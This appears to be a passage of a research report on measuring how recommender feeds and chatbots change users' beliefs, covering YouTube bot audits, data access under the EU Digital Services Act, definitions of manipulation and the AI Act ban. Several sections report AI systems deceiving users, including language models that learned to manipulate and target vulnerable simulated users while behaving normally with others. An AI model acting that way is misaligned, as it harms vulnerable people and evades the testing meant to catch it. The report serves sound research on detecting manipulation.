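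For now, transcripts are more useful for making surveys smaller than for replacing them. If a company surveyed a random sample of users before and after a period of use, adjusting for predictions made from the transcripts, with a correlation of 0.46, would reduce the sample it needed by at most 21%.

### Separating a recommender from its user

A feed's log reflects both what the user wanted and what the recommender offered. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) separated the two with automated accounts that imitated real people. They picked 125 sequences from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans, each made up of 120 YouTube videos that one person had watched. Nearly three quarters of the chosen sequences came from viewers of far-right news, who produced only about 1% of all such sequences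 in the records.

For each sequence, four accounts watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the 60 videos that the real person had watched next. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One took the top video in the sidebar, another took a random video from the sidebar, and the third took a random video from the homepage.

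The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real users had, and the gap was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate news. Far-right videos almost disappeared from their sidebars within about 30 videos but stayed longer on the homepage.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch on YouTube mostly reflects their own preferences. Their design supports this for the next 60 videos, but it cannot show where the preferences came from. It could not distinguish someone who had acquired far-right tastes through years of recommendations from someone who had them before joining, if their previous 60 videos were the same. The real person may also have found many of the later videos through recommendations. Like other audits with automated accounts, the experiment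 measures exposure, not beliefs.

### The missing observational studies

G-methods are well suited to records of real use, but no known observational study has used a marginal structural model or the g-formula to estimate how feed or chatbot use affects beliefs. *Adjusting for Unmeasured Confounding in Marginal Structural Models with Propensity-Score Fixed Effects* (2021) notes that only a handful of social scientists had used marginal structural models for any subject. One reason is that many social scientists do not believe their data contain every confounder.

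Social scientists more often use *fixed effects*, which compare each person with the same person at other times. This removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as upbringing. The closest study of social media, *Casual Social Media Use among the Youth* (2023), takes this approach, though its outcome is political participation. It argues that most of the important confounders, including personality and family background, do not change, but interest in politics does. A teenager who gets excited about an election may spend more time on social media and also go to a rally, and fixed effects would attribute the rally to social media. The estimates can also be biased when the outcome affects later use, as when the teenager follows new accounts after the rally.

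The study separately estimates whether political activity online leads to political activity offline, using casual social media use as an instrumental variable. The estimate would be misleading if casual use also leads directly to offline activity, for example when someone sees a march announced while scrolling and attends without first doing anything political online.

The 2021 paper extends marginal structural models to allow for hidden confounders that stay constant over time, by giving each person their own baseline in the model of who gets the treatment. Chatbot records would suit this approach because they contain many observations of each user. OpenAI had three months of daily labels for thousands of people. Researchers could have applied the method if OpenAI had repeated its survey every two weeks, with questions about loneliness and about bereavements, breakups and other events that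 could affect both loneliness and use.

### Who can get the data

Outsiders can rarely do this work because companies hold users' histories. The main legal route to access is Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers have had a right to publicly accessible data since 2023. The EU adopted the detailed procedure for requesting non-public data in July 2025 and opened its application portal that October, according to *Puppets or partners?* (2026).

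*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) says that to get non-public data, researchers must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests and publish their results free of charge. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) notes that they may be based anywhere in the world, but they must be studying systemic risks to the EU.

Access has been slow even for public data. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes unexplained rejections, delays of weeks or months, and data that differ from what ordinary users see. For non-public data, researchers have to request specific records without knowing which ones the platform keeps, a problem described in *The Great Data Standoff* (2025). The 2025 rules introduce data inventories, which should help, but the rules don't specify which kinds of data platforms must provide. Funding is also an obstacle, because researchers often need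 data to win a grant and a grant to have time to apply for data (*Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2025).

The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using the route to non-public data to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. This investigation concerns traffic rather than beliefs. A study of cumulative effects would need much more data, with months of individual histories linked to surveys that the platform does not have.

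On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to come under these rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, interprets this as covering the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine consider the question open, because OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", which might include the chat function.

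The answer matters for research on beliefs because someone who discusses their marriage with ChatGPT every night may never use the search function, as someone asking for today's news does. The right to public data would help researchers little in either case, because the conversations are private.

Users can donate their own records without going through the company, as Moore and colleagues' participants did. Those participants came forward only after they had been harmed, so there was no earlier measure of their beliefs. The researchers also could not determine which model nine of the 19 had used. Future studies could get the earlier measure by recruiting a random sample of users, surveying them, and collecting their chats some months later. For feeds, browser extensions can record the posts users scrolled past as well as the ones they opened, but not what they see in phone apps. Neither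 donated records nor browser extensions reveal the probabilities with which the system chose its outputs.

Privacy also limits what researchers can share. Mehta and colleagues plan to release their yes-or-no labels without the message text. This protects the donors, but nobody else will be able to check whether something in the text explains the results. A safer way to use full text is to run an agreed analysis inside the company and release only the totals.

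Outside researchers have worked with companies on studies of users. Sharma and colleagues included researchers from the University of Toronto, and Phang and colleagues included several from MIT. Such collaborations depend on the company's agreement, and Moore and colleagues want companies to commit to sharing anonymised records with independent researchers. They ask for borderline cases as well as cases of confirmed harm. The borderline cases could supply part of the comparison group that the 19 donated logs lack.

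## When a measured shift counts as manipulation

In Kalla's eight-week trial, the covert chatbot more plausibly counts as manipulation than the openly persuasive conversation does, although it changed opinions only about a tenth as much. A good teacher may change beliefs more than either. So even a perfect estimate of how much a system changed people's beliefs can't show whether it manipulated them.

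Some definitions don't separate manipulation from other kinds of influence. El-Sayed and Brown (2024) cite one that defines AI persuasion as any process by which an AI system alters its users' beliefs, which would include good tutoring software. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) finds no agreed definition of manipulation but identifies four factors that definitions tend to depend on: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Two further criteria are whether the influence bypassed the person's reasoning and whether the person would endorse the change.

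### Incentive and intent

A system has an *incentive* to change its users if changing them would increase its reward in training. One way to check is to draw a diagram of what affects what, then look for a path from the system's choices, through users' beliefs or preferences, to its reward. A feed trained to maximise clicks over many visits has such a path.

Experiments on users can't show that a system has an incentive to manipulate them, because that evidence comes from the company's training methods. An incentive doesn't prove manipulation, since the system may never learn to act on it. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that a language model can learn manipulative tactics by imitating the novels and web pages in its training data.

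*Intent* separates systematic influence from accidents. On their definition, a system intends an effect if its behaviour can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that effect serves some objective, whether or not the system is conscious. One test they discuss is whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different consequences. Researchers could try this on a copy of an assistant by giving it conversations in which the user resists one argument but accepts another. If the assistant keeps switching to whatever moves the user towards the same conclusion, the influence is unlikely to be accidental.

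*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests either inferring intention from the designers' aims or replacing it with foreseeable harm, as in negligence law. Effect estimates matter more under the foreseeable harm standard. If a company's own trial has shown that a feed makes people lonelier and the company keeps running it, the company can hardly call the loneliness unforeseeable.

### Covertness and bypassed reasoning

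Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. In their view, influence that people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't.

It is hard to decide what people must be unaware of for influence to count as covert, since hardly anyone knows how a feed ranks posts. When Piccardi and colleagues rearranged feeds on X, three quarters of participants noticed no change, including in the trial that made people warmer towards the other party. If covertness alone were the test, that trial would count as manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

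Researchers can measure how much an effect depends on concealment by telling a random half of participants the system's aim. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as covertly steering someone towards a hidden objective. It compares belief shifts in this way to test an interface that exposes manipulative tactics. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a card quoting the chatbot's instructions halved the shift in opinion, so up to half of the effect may have depended on concealment.

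If an effect shrinks after disclosure, that is at most suggestive of manipulation, because people also discount a salesperson's honest arguments. Manipulation can also persist after disclosure, since someone may know that an app is designed to keep them scrolling and still be unable to stop.

Asking people whether they noticed any influence is less reliable, because the question prompts them to say yes. Researchers could instead ask an open question about what the system was trying to do, and compare the answers with those of a group whose system had no hidden aim.

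The idea of bypassed reasoning is meant to cover influence that works even when people know about it. It is hard to apply because many harmless influences aren't arguments. A moving story can change someone's mind, and a graphic warning about smoking may work without telling smokers anything new.

Comparing how well true and false content persuade people provides some evidence of manipulation. Costello and colleagues found that a language model was much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when they told it to give only accurate information, which means much of its success depended on falsehoods. This is good evidence of deception but weaker evidence that the model bypassed people's reasoning, since someone who trusts a fabricated report and changes their mind may be reasoning well from bad evidence.

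A more direct test would vary the quality of the arguments while keeping their tone, length and friendliness the same. If weak arguments worked as well as strong ones, people probably weren't responding to the reasons. Checking each statement for accuracy isn't enough, because true statements can mislead. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of discouraging someone from boarding a plane by telling them about recent crashes. A survey could catch this by asking people afterwards how likely they think a flight is to crash.

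### Harm and endorsement

Under one definition, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. This compares her outcomes with and without the action, so randomised trials can estimate average harm when people agree on what "better off" means, as they mostly do for loneliness or lost savings. For factual beliefs, researchers can check whether people moved towards the truth. But people disagree about which changes in political opinion leave someone better off. Turning on X's algorithm moved users' views 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, which some would call harm and others an improvement.

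Some researchers avoid this dispute by classing all intentional influence as manipulation. That definition would include software that chooses the order of maths exercises, which is useful only because it influences pupils. Manipulation may not require harm. For example, making everyone an organ donor by default saves lives, but partly by relying on people's reluctance to fill in forms.

Researchers can also let users judge the shift. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Any trial with a survey at the start and end could add these questions.

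The second question is weak because a system can produce approval along with the change. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. A trial can measure this by treating approval as another outcome. Suppose that at the end, researchers describe the same change to both groups, such as coming to prefer a chatbot's company to a friend's, and ask whether they approve of it. If 30% of the reference group and 70% of the chatbot's users approve, using the chatbot has raised approval by 40 percentage points.

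This doesn't make the later approval worthless, since people who have learned a language may also value it more than people who never tried. Approval would count for more if users still approved after learning how the system had influenced them, and if their approval lasted for months after they stopped using it.

### When past and future selves disagree

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what a system should do when a person's earlier and later preferences conflict. The paper's starting point is the *Markov decision process*, a standard model of sequential decisions. A system in state s takes an action a, which leads to a new state s′, and a fixed *reward function* R(s, a, s′) scores the result.

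They add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges the system. The reward function becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), and the probability of what happens next becomes

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

An action can change a person's preferences as well as the world, so its score depends on whether we use the preferences they had before the action or after it.

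In their main example, a feed can show Bob conspiracy content. Bob doesn't want it and scores it −100, but seeing it once turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores it +100. Suppose the feed makes ten decisions and doing nothing always scores 0.

| Who scores all ten decisions? | Always show it | Never show it |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at the start | −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at each moment | +800 | 0 |
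| Bob as he is at the end | +1,000 | 0 |

The original Bob would want the feed never to show him conspiracies, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while the later Bob would want it always to show them. Knowing exactly how the feed changes him doesn't settle which Bob's preferences should count.

We can't settle the question from the numbers either. Suppose the feed offered piano lessons, which Bob hated at first and then loved. All the scores could be the same, yet many people would now side with the later Bob. Carroll, Foote and colleagues make the general point that a different story with identical mathematics can make the same influence look desirable.

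They compare eight rules for choosing whose preferences a system should satisfy.

| Preferences that count | What the feed should do with Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Current ones, at each moment | Show conspiracies | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final ones | Show conspiracies | Allows any change that people end up approving |
| Initial ones | Do nothing | Can lock people into views they would have outgrown |
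| Those the person would have had without the system | Do nothing | Gives up on improving on unaided change |
| Current ones, but the system must not alter how preferences develop | Do nothing | Often rules out everything except inaction |
| Current ones, looking only one step ahead | Do nothing | Still allows clickbait, and makes systems less capable |
| One "correct" set, chosen in advance | Depends on the set | Somebody has to decide what is correct |
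| All those the person could come to have | Do nothing | One dissenting set can veto any action |

Relying on initial preferences doesn't even guarantee that a system will leave people as they are. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants to be a poet but would never pursue it unaided. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life. According to his initial preferences, the assistant should make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he becomes. The rule based on unaided change gives the same answer, because without the assistant he would still want to be a poet.

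The last rule in the table is the most cautious about harm. It accepts a policy π only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total score according to θ, and π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the acceptable policies, it picks one that can't be improved for any θ without making it worse for another. A maths tutor passes if the pupil would prefer it to no tutor at every stage of learning. But "every θ" includes people whom the user would become only under some other policy, so a version of Bob who will never exist can block something the real Bob wants.

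Carroll, Foote and colleagues conclude that each of the eight rules either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their deliberately simple examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would. They remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help friends whose wishes change without having a theory of whose wishes count. The safest course for a researcher is to report users' judgments from before and after a change separately. If users reject the change both times, the researcher doesn't have to choose which judgment counts.

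### Unaided change as a baseline

The "natural shift" that Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022 uses a random feed to stand in for having no recommender, but a random feed also influences users. If two thirds of a site's videos are about crime, a random feed will mostly show crime videos, and the preferences of anyone who comes to like what they see often will shift towards them.

Even a perfect estimate of how people would change without the system wouldn't be a moral standard. Some people become lonelier or more extreme when left alone, so a system that helped them would move them far from that baseline. A harmful system could keep people close to the baseline if they would have deteriorated in the same way without it.

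Carroll and colleagues reply in their 2022 paper that a departure from the baseline only flags a policy for further investigation. They admit that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that the method will penalise some safe policies. This is a good defence of using the baseline for screening, where a false alarm only leads to an unnecessary investigation. It is weaker when they also use the baseline as a penalty during training, because training then steers the system away from beneficial changes before anyone has inspected them. Screening can also miss harm, so a company should compare a policy with several baselines and measure outcomes such as loneliness directly.

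### Harm concentrated in a few users

An average effect can hide serious harm to a minority. Suppose one chatbot raises everyone's paranoia by 0.04 SD, while another raises it by 2 SD in a vulnerable 2% of users and does not affect the rest. Both have an average effect of 0.04 SD. But if scores follow a bell curve and the vulnerable users start out like everyone else, the second chatbot pushes many more people to extreme scores.

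| | Average effect | Users per million more than 3 SD above the original average |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 0 | 1,350 |
| Small effect on everyone | 0.04 SD | 1,540 |
| Large effect on 2% | 0.04 SD | 4,500 |

In a trial with 1,000 people in each group, researchers would expect one or two extreme scores without a chatbot and four or five with the second chatbot, too few to tell the groups apart reliably. They can recruit more people who are likely to be vulnerable, using criteria set before the trial, and report extreme scores as well as averages. A large enough trial would show that the second chatbot pushed at least 0.3% of users past the line. It wouldn't show which users those were, because some people would have crossed the line anyway.

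Training can produce this pattern. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to get positive feedback from simulated users, and manipulation and deception reliably emerged. They also studied cases in which no more than 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll explains that the model learned to target the most vulnerable users while acting normally with everyone else. Testing an assistant only on typical users can therefore miss the manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the study doesn't show how often deployed assistants target vulnerable users.

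### What the EU ban requires

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems, and the ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator. Article 5(1)(a) sets four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
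3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. This leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

According to the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a plausible causal link must also connect the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The Commission notes in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that the guidelines aren't binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the law means.

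The third condition, that people take a decision they "would not have otherwise taken", is a claim about potential outcomes, so a randomised trial is directly relevant to it. But a shift in a survey answer isn't enough to count as manipulation. The trial on X showed that an algorithm changed opinions, but not that it impaired anyone's ability to decide or that a harmful decision followed. The European Commission does count interference with how people form opinions and beliefs, but only if the impact is substantial. An effect as small as the 0.034 SD in Kalla's trial would probably not be enough if it were spread evenly over all users, but it might be if it were concentrated in a few people.

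Nobody has to prove that a person intended the manipulation. The guidelines give the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because human feedback rewards them in training. The company has a defence if the manipulation is incidental and it took appropriate steps to prevent likely significant harm, so whether it tested for such effects could matter a great deal.

The harm may be physical, psychological or financial. The European Commission recognises that psychological harm can build up over time and is difficult to measure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says other factors include how many people are affected, how vulnerable they are and whether the harm can be reversed. An appeal to emotion falls outside the ban if the system is transparent and gives accurate information. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the threshold is high and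 partly subjective, but notes that data protection law and the Digital Services Act also restrict manipulative design.

A company can violate the ban on manipulation even if its system has a small average effect on users. Authorities normally consider how a technique would affect an average member of the group it targets, but they don't have to show that it distorted the decisions of any particular percentage of people. When manipulation is highly personalised or harms a vulnerable group, they may examine its effect on specific individuals. In one of the European Commission's examples, a well-being chatbot encourages excessive exercise. Even if most users would ignore the advice, the ban can apply if some can reasonably be expected to follow it and suffer harm such as a heart attack.

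Authorities can also act before the harm happens if they have sufficient indication that it is likely. That indication can come from existing scientific knowledge and from information about the system's effects in real life. Trials and usage logs could both contribute.

Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. No enforcement of the manipulation ban appears to have become public by early December 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes a case about incidents at AI laboratories.
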